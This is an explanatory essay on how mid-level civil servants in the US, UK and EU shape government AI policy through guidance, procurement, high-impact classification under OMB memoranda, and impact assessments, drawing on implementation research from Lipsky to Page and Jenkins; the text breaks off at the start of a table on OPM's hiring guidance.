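# How Much Mid-Level Civil Servants Shape AI Policy Through Implementation

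## Who mid-level civil servants are and how an AI policy reaches them

Mid-level civil servants are career officials who rank below a government's political and senior executive leadership and above the staff who deal with the public case by case. They draft guidance, prepare contracts, review systems and keep the records that auditors rely on. Governments already use AI in ways that affect people directly. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them.

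Laws and orders about AI systems are written in general terms, so officials still have to decide whether a given system counts as risky, what its supplier must hand over and who checks it before use. These decisions are part of implementation, which is everything officials do to turn an adopted policy into practice, from guidance to contracts to daily use. It is hard to establish how much the outcome depends on the particular officials involved, because superiors may correct them and another person in the same post might have done the same thing.

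### Grades and functions

Mid-level civil servants are defined by what they do, and their grade is only a rough guide. In the United States, most white-collar career staff are paid under the General Schedule, a scale from GS-1 to GS-15. The U.S. Code ranks the grades by the difficulty and responsibility of the work, and GS-1 work allows "little or no latitude" for independent judgement. Officials who draft guidance or review AI systems are usually between GS-12 and GS-15. The Senior Executive Service and political appointees rank above them, and most of the appointees leave with the president who chose them. No statute defines "mid-level", so the group's boundaries are a matter of convention.

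The UK civil service has five broad grade bands. According to the Institute for Government's *Grade structures of the civil service*, the lowest covers administrative support and operational delivery, and policy officers appear at the level of Higher and Senior Executive Officer. The next band up, Grades 6 and 7, holds experienced officials with significant policy responsibilities. Mid-level here means these last two bands, which sit below the Senior Civil Service. In the 2026 figures from Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics*, Higher and Senior Executive Officers made up 31.3% of the workforce, and Grades 6 and 7 made up 16.7%, up from 9.7% ten years earlier. The Senior Civil Service made up 1.5%. Nearly half of UK civil servants are therefore mid-level, though most of them have nothing to do with AI policy.

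At the European Commission, policy officers usually hold grades AD 5 to AD 12 on the administrators' scale. Heads of unit, whom the Commission calls middle management, can hold grades AD 9 to AD 14. Directors and directors-general are senior management, and the commissioners and their private offices make up the political layer.

The lower boundary separates mid-level officials from street-level bureaucrats, who deal directly with citizens and have room for judgement in each case, such as caseworkers and police officers. UK staffing fits this distinction fairly well. According to Civil Service World, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, has the highest share of staff at Executive Officer grade or below (76.4%). At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which has few front-line services, 95.1% of staff are above that grade. A caseworker decides one claim at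 a time, while an official who writes the operating rules for a fraud-detection tool affects every claim the tool processes, usually without meeting a claimant.

Every US federal agency must have a chief AI officer, who is responsible for the agency's AI use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind federal agencies, sets this requirement, and the current version is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21. In the two dozen largest agencies, the job is above mid-level because the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, and serves as vice-chair of a governance board under the deputy secretary. Smaller agencies can fill the role at GS-14, so their chief AI officers may well be mid-level.

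The chief AI officer's duties include maintaining the inventory of AI uses, tracking which uses count as high-impact, setting up reviews and overseeing compliance across the agency. In a large department one executive cannot do all this alone, so analysts at GS-13 to GS-15 presumably do most of it. The number of such analysts varies. Langevin found that some chief AI officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others are acting or combine the role with unrelated portfolios and have little support. The job also includes promoting AI. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

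### From statute to inventory entry

Suppose a US agency wants software that reads job applications and picks out the qualified candidates. The rules for this purchase start with two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, required agencies to list their AI uses and required OMB to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance. Neither statute specifies how an agency should treat a tool for screening applicants.

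Presidents then steer the guidance by executive order. Executive Order 14179, of 23 January 2025, made American dominance in AI the stated policy. It also directed OMB to revise the Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI to match, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Ten weeks later OMB issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it, titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no replacement for either.

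Each agency had 180 days to publish a compliance plan and must publish a new one every two years until 2036. In these plans, agencies assign general duties to specific offices and set procedures for carrying them out. Most of the plans came out in September and October 2025. According to Langevin's comparison of them, the General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, sends potential high-impact uses to a dedicated AI safety team. The Department of Labor built its own assessment form. The small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, whose work includes some of the most contested uses of algorithms, was still writing its procedure.

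Under M-25-22, a purchase starts with a cross-functional team, which may include people from acquisition, IT, security, privacy, civil rights and legal offices. The team draws up an initial list of risks. Before approaching the market, the agency must also estimate whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses, and it must tell bidders the answer where practicable. The contract must then secure what later steps require, such as enough information from the vendor to complete an impact assessment and the right to test the system on data the vendor has not seen. The contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign and change the contract, commits the government to those terms.

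If the tool is high-impact, the agency completes an impact assessment, a structured record of the system's purpose, risks and safeguards, before deploying it. Finally, the agency adds the tool to its use case inventory, a yearly public list of its AI uses. For the 2025 round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report twenty everyday uses in bulk, such as drafting documents and generating code, but called for a separate entry for any other use. Each separate entry includes a multiple-choice field for whether the use is high-impact.

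Public documents establish who does the work at some of these steps and leave it to inference at others.

| Step | Whose name it carries | Who typically does the work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Committee staff and legislative drafters | General practice |
| Executive order | The president | White House staff and lawyers | General practice |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | OMB's director | OMB policy analysts, probably in the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer | Inferred from the office that fields agencies' questions |
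| Compliance plan | The agency or its chief AI officer | The chief AI officer's staff, with legal and privacy officials | Inferred from the officer's duties |
| Contract | The contracting officer | Contracting officer and cross-functional team | OMB prescribes the team |
| Impact assessment | The official who accepts the risk | Programme staff, then an independent reviewer | OMB prescribes the review and signature; authorship inferred |
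| Inventory entry | The agency | Programme staff supply answers, the chief AI officer's staff compile them | OMB makes the officer responsible; the rest inferred |

### The high-impact rule

Most of the safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These are civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to employment, housing, credit, education and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets, including sensitive information. An official applying this definition therefore has to establish both what the decision affects and how much it relies on the AI. OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight, so having a person in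 the loop does not by itself exempt a system.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, interpreted the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). In OPM's view, the test depends on what actually justifies the decision. An AI summary is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the applicant's documents, checks them against the criteria and reaches a conclusion on that record, but it is one if officials simply ratify what the software produced. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how carefully officials read the documents. OPM consulted OMB but presented this as its own view, and it left each agency responsible for its own determinations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts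 to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that this reasoning lets a tool weigh heavily on an outcome and still escape the high-impact category.

To make the test easier to apply, OMB listed fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, decisions on eligibility for benefits, and pre-employment screening, which would cover the software in the example. But the presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the fifteen areas, which is the same test an official would use to rebut it. This weakens the presumption, because an official may conclude that a use never came under it, and OPM pointed out that some hiring uses do not.

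An official may also conclude that a presumed use does not meet the definition, but must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The text does not mention the officer's approval, although the officer may reopen the question at any time, OMB may ask for the determination, and the agency must publish a summary with reasons. OMB did not specify the rank of the "appropriate agency official" who decides.

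A finding that the use is high-impact brings seven minimum practices with it:

- testing before deployment, with a plan for reducing risks
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring for poor performance and harm
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal for people the system affects, when appropriate
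- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses, and must safely stop any use that does not comply. There are two exceptions. A small, time-limited pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The officer may also grant a waiver exempting a particular system from a particular requirement, on the ground that compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

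Waivers require much more formality than classification. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, and OMB forbids delegating that power. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and OMB must be notified of it within 30 days. A less senior official can determine, by written notice, that a presumed use falls outside the definition. On paper, this lets lower-level officials grant a larger exemption than a waiver, because the determination removes all seven practices at once.

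### Deciding, drafting and advising

Officials can influence a policy by deciding, drafting or advising, and the impact assessment for the hiring tool involves all three. The official who signs to accept the risk has the authority to decide. OMB wants agencies to place that authority at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with someone accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve, which in many agencies would mean a programme manager. Whoever writes the assessment has influence through drafting, because the signer sees the benefits and harms that the writer chose to describe, in the writer's terms. The independent reviewer, who must come from inside the agency but not from the development team, can only advise. The reviewer's comments go into the file and must reach the signer, who can go ahead regardless.

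Drafting is the easiest of these to underrate, because the drafter does not sign the final document. A superior with forty documents to approve will tend to change the ones that look wrong and pass the rest, so a competent draft often becomes the policy. This is a general observation about offices, though, and does not show that any particular memorandum was already in its final form when it reached the person who signed it.

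Discretion is also different from leverage. Discretion is the range of choices that a rule leaves to the official applying it. Leverage is the difference a person makes to outcomes, compared with what a likely replacement would have done. The official who classifies the hiring tool has wide discretion, but hardly any leverage if the agency's lawyers, its past practice and OPM's memorandum would have led anyone in that job to the same answer. A junior member of the buying team has no power to decide anything, but has a good deal of leverage if they notice that the draft contract gives the agency no right to test the software and nobody else would have noticed. Estimating leverage therefore always involves judging what someone else would have done in the same job.

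### Whose work it was

A footnote in M-25-22 repeats M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI, but it has "the primary basis" where M-25-21 has "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a buying team that used only the footnote could leave out systems that M-25-21 covers. The footnote refers to M-25-21 for the meaning, so the broader wording presumably governs. Both memoranda bear the same date, and the same OMB director, Russell Vought, signed them. Readers outside OMB cannot tell who wrote each phrase or whether the difference was deliberate.

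This attribution problem recurs at nearly every step. When the White House (2025) announced the two memoranda, it quoted Lynne Parker, a senior science adviser, and Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, not the people who drafted them. OPM's hiring memorandum went out under its director's name, with a programme mailbox for questions. Inventory entries submitted to OMB include an email address, but agencies may replace it with a general one in the public version. A leader's name on a document does not prove whether the leader wrote it, and the main choices in a memorandum may well have come from senior leaders.

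Claims about staff influence therefore rest on indirect evidence of uneven quality. The most common kind comes from agencies applying the same rule differently. FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies reported high-impact AI uses for 2025. At the extremes, *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports two of nearly 450 uses at the Department of Health and Human Services, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. Differences this large are good evidence that the rule's text did not determine the result, but weak evidence about who did, because agencies also have different missions and leaders. Comparisons of similar systems under the same leadership are more informative.

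Changes between drafts can help identify who shaped a policy, since someone must have made each one. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA set 19 October 2026 as the date for its new AI contract language to take effect, with changes that some industry groups had requested in public comments. This shows where the pressure came from, but not who inside GSA accepted the changes. A change may also result from outside events. Internal guidance from June 2025, which FedScoop obtained, set a deadline of 4 November for that year's inventories, and OMB's final instructions moved it to 22 December. Most of the government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November, which probably explains the delay better than any official's preference.

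Testimony can provide evidence of motives that documents don't record. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies were "too often" treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and that the memorandum was meant for the "overly cautious" ones. This suggests that people in the agencies had read the rule more strictly than the centre wanted, and had slowed adoption enough to prompt a correction. But Starr is a senior official arguing for more AI, and he didn't say how many agencies were involved or who within them had been cautious. Drafters, in contrast, may overstate their own influence, since people tend to remember their part as larger than it was. Both kinds of account are strongest when someone with no stake in the matter confirms them.

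Internal records are the best evidence. A marked-up draft or an email chain can establish who proposed a phrase, who resisted it and who gave way, though even a complete file cannot show what someone else in the same job would have done. Such records are rarely public, and AI may make them less complete. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, and agencies may destroy some AI-made intermediate records once the next version exists. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported a related worry that agencies using AI to write regulations will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. An analyst who asks a chatbot for a first draft and then edits it may leave behind only the edited text, which does not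 show which choices the analyst made.

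## What research on policy implementation says about power below the leadership

There are few records of who wrote what in AI policy, so much of the case for staff influence rests on older research into welfare, policing, housing and job creation. Many political scientists began studying implementation in the 1970s, when programmes that Congress had passed and funded kept turning out differently from what their sponsors had promised. Few of them studied the middle of the hierarchy. According to ANZSOG's *Street-level bureaucrats and policy entrepreneurship* (2021), a digest of work by Nissim Cohen and Neomi Aviram, most studies of how bureaucrats influence policy design have looked at high-level officials. The best-known work on discretion concerns front-line staff.

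### How routines become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges make public policy, although their job is supposedly to carry it out. He first points out that these workers have too little time to treat each person individually. In one court he cites, 72% of cases took a minute or less. Their agencies' goals are also vague or conflicting, and managers have no good measure of whether staff are achieving them.

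Workers still have to make choices when they have rules to follow. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones, and no police officer could make an arrest for every offence seen in a day. Workers therefore develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into types or quickly deciding who seems trustworthy. These shortcuts last because managers see little of what happens in each encounter. When a whole workforce uses them, they determine who gets what, and in Lipsky's words they "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

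Employees of Boston's public housing authority defeated a rule that its leaders wrote specifically to remove discretion. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, the authority decided to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Anyone who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and wanted to keep serving the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office.

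A second case comes from the Veterans Administration, whose hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list, but hospitals admitted very few of them. When the agency allowed outpatient care, one hospital enrolled 148 patients in its new programme in five months, and its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved from the old list to the new programme. The doctors had evidently been using the exception to provide the care they thought right.

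Lipsky saw limits to the power of frontline staff, since political and administrative officials above them set the rules, benefit levels and eligibility categories. The people who draft AI guidance would belong to that higher group, so in Lipsky's account they are closer to the managers who try to limit workers' discretion than to the workers who defend it.

### Whether the argument fits staff who write rules

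Lipsky attributed the behaviour he described to five working conditions: inadequate resources, demand that grows to meet supply, unclear goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who have not chosen to be there. He warned that his analysis was less likely to apply where these conditions are absent.

The research on unclear goals applies best to AI policy. OMB wants agencies to adopt AI faster and also to protect the public from its risks, and it often makes the same chief AI officer responsible for both. Nobody has told the officer's staff how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Performance is also hard to measure, since an agency can count completed impact assessments but not the harms they prevented.

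The other conditions fit less well. Resources can be short, since some chief AI officers have very little support. But Lipsky pointed out that officials away from the front line can sometimes judge whether more information would be worth the effort. An analyst drafting guidance has time to call a lawyer, while a police officer breaking up a bar fight has to act at once. The analyst also seldom meets the people the rule will affect, and is more likely to hear from agencies and suppliers, which are organised and deal with the government year after year. And while a supervisor rarely watches a welfare interview, superiors and lawyers normally read a draft before it binds anyone.

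Lipsky's theory is therefore a poor match for writing guidance but a better one for classifying AI systems. An official who must classify a few hundred systems by a deadline is handling cases, and the principal-basis test does not settle all of them. Such officials very likely develop rules of thumb, such as treating any system involved in recruitment as high-impact, or treating no system as high-impact if a person signs the decision. The overcautious agencies that OPM's Adam Starr complained of may have been using a rule of the first kind. These shortcuts also affect more people than a caseworker's do, because each classification covers everyone on whom the agency uses the system.

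Lipsky's account of where subordinates get their power also applies to officials who have no contact with the public. It draws on the sociologist David Mechanic, who traced that power to expertise, willingness to put in effort, and positions that control information. Doctors come to depend on ward attendants when they informally leave dosage decisions to them, and judges come to depend on probation officers when they leave sentencing to them. Similarly, an executive with no time to read an AI system's test results depends on the analyst who has read them.

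### Seventy agreements

*Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, describes a programme that went wrong although almost everybody was in favour, unlike Boston's plan, which failed because staff disliked it. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal in Oakland, California. A private company would then lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. According to O'Toole's retelling in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local actors seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground. Pressman and Wildavsky found the causes "prosaic and everyday". Many participants had to approve many things and then keep to what they had agreed.

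Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* counts 70 separate agreements. If each agreement independently has the same probability *p* of being reached, the chance of reaching all *n* of them is *pⁿ*.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of getting all 10 | Chance of getting all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 95% | 60% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 11% | about 1 in 6 million |

Even when each participant is 99% likely to agree, the project has slightly less than an even chance overall. When each is 80% likely to agree, the odds fall below even at the fourth agreement. *Implementation* concludes, according to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book, that federal programmes face so many obstacles that it is incredible they are ever carried out.

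But governments do carry out many programmes, so the calculation must be wrong somewhere. In 1982 Elinor Bowen argued that its mistake was to treat each approval as a single, independent attempt, when officials who get a refusal usually try again. If each of the 70 agreements has an 80% chance and officials can try three times, the chance of securing any one agreement rises to 99.2%, and the chance of securing all 70 rises from 1 in 6 million to 57%. With four tries it is 89%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chance of approval stays the same after a refusal, and an office that objected on principle will probably object again.

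Officials can also bundle approvals. If they could combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with an 80% chance of approval, the project would have an 11% chance of success with one try at each package and a 92% chance with three. They can also go first to the office whose consent will persuade others, or shrink the proposal so that fewer people have to agree to it.

Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) found that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. The table is therefore better read as an illustration of how quickly small doubts add up than as a forecast for any programme.

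The dispute matters because it changes where mid-level staff have power. In the original calculation, everyone who must approve the project can stop it, and nobody can do much to save it. If Bowen is right, a good deal depends on the person, typically mid-level, who manages the sequence of approvals and knows which office to see first, what to bundle and when to ask again. The cross-functional teams that OMB prescribes for AI purchases are a form of bundling.

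AI rules also differ from the Oakland project because some routes need far fewer agreements than others. One official can take a use that is presumed to be high-impact out of that category by written notice. If high-impact systems had to pass five approvals, with a 90% chance at each, only 59% would get through at the first attempt, while the notice would avoid all five. Each approval that OMB adds for high-impact systems therefore gives programme staff another reason to want a system kept out of that category.

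### Unclear rules and contested rules

In the 1980s implementation research had two main camps. Top-down researchers started from the law and asked why officials departed from it, while bottom-up researchers, like Lipsky before them, started from the people doing the work and asked what policy they were in effect making. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland suggested that each camp was right about different policies, depending on a policy's ambiguity (how unclear its goals or methods are) and conflict (how far the people involved disagree about them).

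| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's name for it | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative implementation | Whether staff have the resources |
| Low | High | Political implementation | Who has the power to compel or bargain |
| High | Low | Experimental implementation | Who takes part, and local conditions |
| High | High | Symbolic implementation | Which local coalition is stronger |

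A "symbolic" policy can still have effects, despite the name. Its text commits people to a cause without telling them what to do, so local actors fight over its meaning. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016) used the distinction in a study of Greek higher education, *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*. They wrote that when a policy is bitterly contested, political power determines the result if the policy is clear, and the strength of local coalitions does if it is unclear.

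The US requirement to publish an AI use case inventory is mostly administrative implementation. OMB set the form and the deadline, and there has been little open argument over whether agencies should list their systems. How well such a rule works should depend on resources, and the delay of the 2025 round around the government shutdown is consistent with that. An analyst can compile the inventory well or badly but has little room to change its purpose.

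The principal-basis test, by contrast, is ambiguous. OPM had to write its own account of what the test means in hiring, and still left each agency to decide. People also disagree about the aim, as Starr and Quinn Anex-Ries did over OPM's memorandum. This combination of ambiguity and conflict makes it symbolic implementation, and the result in each agency should depend on whether, for example, the civil rights office or the office that wants the tool has more allies. In an agency where everyone wants the tool, conflict is low and the same test becomes experimental implementation, so the result may depend a good deal on who takes part in the decision.

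Agencies differ widely in the share of uses they call high-impact, as one would expect under an ambiguous rule, but they also have different missions, so the spread is a weak test of Matland's model. Sorting policies by ambiguity is also somewhat circular, because officials can change how ambiguous a policy is. OPM tried to do this with its memorandum, and officials who write such guidance partly decide how much discretion the next official will have.

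### Officials who ask for direction

A broad instruction gives staff an opportunity to shape policy, but they may not want to use it. *Policy bureaucracy* (Page and Jenkins, 2005) offers the most direct evidence on this, from interviews with 140 mid-level UK civil servants. Some had helped originate policies that the Labour Party later adopted as manifesto commitments. Others had worked on the formula that distributes billions of pounds in grants to local government, or had recommended that a minister let a controversial publisher take over a national newspaper.

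The mid-level civil servants in Page and Jenkins's research often received very broad instructions from ministers or senior officials, which left much to personal interpretation. They sought guidance from above rather than following their own preferences, a habit Page and Jenkins call "invited authority". An official would work out what the minister probably wanted, start on that assumption, and go back for direction or approval at each important or politically sensitive stage. Some relied on frequent contact with the minister, while others had only a sense of the government's general direction.

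Their reasons were practical. A proposal has to survive scrutiny by superiors, other departments and politicians, and is unlikely to do so without support from the top. The officials didn't feel they had much discretion, and they didn't seem to mind.

The mid-level officials Page and Jenkins studied were not subject experts. Most changed jobs fairly often, and what they learned was how to move a policy through government: whom to consult, how to advise a minister in time, and how to handle other ministries and outside groups. Page and Jenkins call this "improvised expertise". The political scientist Paul 't Hart (2006), in a review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, preferred "process expertise", which is clearer. Page and Jenkins thought this kind of expertise kept officials from becoming zealots for one policy or captives of one interest group. The drawback is that officials may depend on outsiders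 for technical knowledge. An official who moves from pensions policy to an AI post may know when the minister needs to see a paper but have to ask a consultant or supplier whether the system works, which gives that outsider some of the official's influence.

't Hart thought the picture broadly right, partly because of his own research inside Dutch ministries, but "too good to be true". The interviews lasted 20 minutes, barely enough for introductions and background questions, so an official could easily leave out anything awkward. Page and Jenkins did not interview the officials' superiors or their counterparts outside the department, who might have described the officials differently. The resulting account includes little about what staff do when a minister is weak or nasty, when a superior disagrees with them on substance, or when an issue they think important has no political priority.

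This objection is serious because staff influence would be easiest to detect in those situations. Officials may also have more influence than they think. Someone who asks a minister to choose between two options has usually discarded several others first, and can ask for direction only on points that seem worth raising. A minister may expect to be asked whether departments should publish their algorithms, but probably not how a form should define a "significant effect". If Page and Jenkins are right about how officials behave, staff influence should be small on questions leaders care about and much larger on questions that never reach them.

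### Officials with aims of their own

Page and Jenkins mainly criticized principal-agent theory, which is based on a less trusting view of officials. A principal, such as a legislature or a minister, gives a task to an agent, here an official, who knows more about the work and may want something different. In different versions of the theory, bureaucrats seek bigger budgets, more interesting work or freedom from their superiors. An agent may also simply have a different idea of the public interest. Principals know this, so they decide in advance how much discretion to allow and what controls to impose.

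A simple model shows why a leader would give an official any discretion over AI safeguards. Suppose the official's preferred level of strictness differs from the leader's by *d*, and the right level varies from system to system in ways that only the official can see. A fixed rule will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, with errors that average zero and have a variance of *σ²*. If the leader's loss is the square of the error, the average loss under the fixed rule is *σ²*. If the official decides, the loss is *d²*, because the official adjusts to each system but always aims *d* away from the leader's target. The leader therefore does better by delegating when *d²* is less than *σ²*.

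The leader therefore does better by delegating whenever *d²* is smaller than *σ²*. If the official is 2 points stricter than the leader wants, but a fixed rule would typically miss by 3, the leader's loss is 4 from delegating and 9 from the rule. It can make sense to leave a decision to someone you disagree with if the subject is uncertain enough. The same comparison explains why leaders tighten the rules when they start to distrust their staff, or when they learn enough about the subject to write a better rule.

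John Huber and Charles Shipan applied this reasoning to legislation in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They treated a statute's level of detail as a choice by legislators and measured it by the length of laws on similar subjects. They argued that legislators write more detail when they disagree with the executive that will apply the law, provided they have the time and expertise. Congress's AI statutes partly fit this model. They left OMB to work out how agencies should treat particular systems, at a time when few legislators could have predicted what those systems would be. But Congress might have written the same text simply because it was short of time.

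*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) describes two broad ways for leaders to control officials after delegating to them. Administrative procedures set the steps officials must follow, and oversight allows others to monitor what they do. The US rules on AI contain both. An impact assessment is a procedure, and published inventories and summaries let outsiders notice a doubtful classification and complain. But procedures work only if somebody reads the results, and a short public summary may not contain enough for an outsider to see what was wrong.

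It is hard to tell which account is closer to the truth because both predict that officials will do what leaders want on prominent issues, either because officials seek direction or because the controls work. The accounts differ on decisions that leaders cannot easily check. Principal-agent theory implies that officials will then drift towards their own preferences, while Page and Jenkins's findings suggest that they will keep trying to guess what the minister wants. Short interviews with officials can't settle which is right. Comparing the results of different officials doing the same work is a better test, since conscientious guesses at a leader's wishes should vary less between officials than personal preferences do.

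### When software decides the cases

Researchers developed these theories for governments in which a person decided each case. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that this practice was ending in large agencies that process standard claims, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and decides. In what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still decides, but through computer forms that limit the choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides ordinary cases without an official reviewing each one.

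According to Giest and Klievink (2022) in *More than a digital system*, Bovens and Zouridis expected three groups of employees to remain. The first designs and maintains the system, and includes the legal and policy staff who turn legislation into its rules. The second manages the process, and the third handles the public's questions, complaints and objections. They expected discretion to move to the first group, making system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. Many of these people are mid-level civil servants.

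If that is right, automation greatly increases the number of people one mid-level decision can affect. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 benefit claims a year and uses a tool that flags 2% of them for fraud investigation. If an analyst changes the threshold so that the tool flags 3%, another 2,000 claimants a year are investigated. A harsh caseworker would need years to affect as many. Young, Bullock and Lecy argue in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* that AI is speeding up this shift of discretion from frontline caseworkers to the people who design and run the systems.

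Michigan's experience supports much of the claim. The state introduced an automated system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and let go roughly a third of the unemployment agency's staff who dealt directly with citizens. After criticism, the agency had to create new roles to oversee the system and its data. Giest and Klievink found that the organisation of the Dutch childcare allowance changed less, but officials' work changed radically, and faulty decisions about families' allowances followed. In both places, frontline staff had less room to use their judgement. Michigan's new oversight roles also suggest that an agency cannot confine all judgement to the design stage.

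Other research suggests that discretion moves among front-line officials as well as away from them. Many applicants don't fit the categories a system provides, so someone has to handle the exceptions. Those officials may decide according to what they expect their superiors or the software to confirm, which leaves them little of their formal discretion in practice. Officials can also have more discretion than the records show. In Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar's Dutch study of subsidies, the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Managers who relied on those records could easily have concluded that the software had removed discretion that social workers were still using.

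Recent work on AI mostly supports this more mixed picture. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion across levels of government, reducing it in routine tasks and sometimes increasing it in complicated ones by giving staff better information. One of their examples is SALER, a system that flags possible irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants remain free to interpret or override its alerts. Generative AI also requires users to judge what to ask, whether to ask again and whether to believe the answer. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2025 study by Law and Varanasi in which workers in several sectors had taken on checking the software's output and overriding it when necessary.

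But their paper is mainly conceptual, and they chose several of the cases to illustrate AI that supports human judgement. The cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Freedom to override an alert also helps little when an official has forty more to clear by the end of the day, as Lipsky would have predicted.

Under OPM's 2026 hiring memorandum, whether a tool counts as high-impact depends on how carefully frontline staff check its output. A system designer cannot determine that in advance, so on this point discretion has not moved to the system level. But someone, probably a mid-level official, still has to decide how the agency will find out whether staff actually read the documents.

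Bovens and Zouridis's claim also fits rule-based software better than language models. In a program that calculates student grants, someone chose every condition, and a lawyer can compare each one with the statute. When a language model summarises job applications, nobody writes a rule for each case. People still choose the instructions the model receives, the tests it must pass and the cases that go to a person, but a supplier may make many of those choices before the agency sees the product. Discretion may then move from caseworkers to people outside government, unless the agency has staff who know enough to specify what they want and test what they get.

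## Writing the guidance that tells agencies what a rule means

Agencies usually look for guidance before they apply a law or an order. Guidance is official text on how to read and apply a rule, and it is usually not law itself. In the US, the National Archives issued guidance on 21 August 2026 explaining when AI material becomes a federal record, and OPM issued a guidance memo on AI in hiring on 27 August.

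The drafter of this guidance has to read the mandate, define its terms, choose a default for doubtful cases, supply examples and templates, clear the draft with other offices, publish it and answer questions. The drafter's freedom and the people who can overrule the result vary from task to task.

### Reading the mandate

OPM had little formal authority over the high-impact rule, because OMB wrote it. In the memo, OPM said that it did not intend to change OMB's requirements or add stricter ones, and that M-25-21 controls if the two texts conflict. OMB could therefore override OPM's reading by announcing a different one, and any agency can depart from that reading when it classifies its own systems.

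A drafter has some choice over which instructions to read together. OPM read the high-impact rule alongside the administration's hiring policy, which aims to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. The memo opens with a warning that agencies may be compromising "efficiency and quality" by failing to adopt AI. But in M-25-21 OMB also told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". A memo that opened with those safeguards could have applied the same test and left its readers more hesitant to adopt AI. OPM's leaders probably made such a visible choice themselves, though, since faster hiring was already a presidential priority.

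Adam Starr made his remark about "overly cautious" agencies in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post published with the memo. He wrote that OPM reached this view after asking agencies what was stopping them from using AI more widely in hiring. He blamed incentives, because a human resources employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. "Absent clear policy, many people freeze," he wrote, and the memo would give them a "documented, defensible route". If he is right, the memo works more by giving nervous officials something to point to if anyone later blames them than by explaining a difficult phrase.

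### Defining the terms

OPM interprets the principal-basis test as depending on what justifies a decision, so an official's approval is not enough by itself. For human review to be the justification, OPM expects the official to review the supporting data independently and evaluate the reasoning before adopting the AI's work. The file must document these steps.

OPM applied this reasoning to seven kinds of use.

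| Use of AI | OPM generally considers it not high-impact if | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
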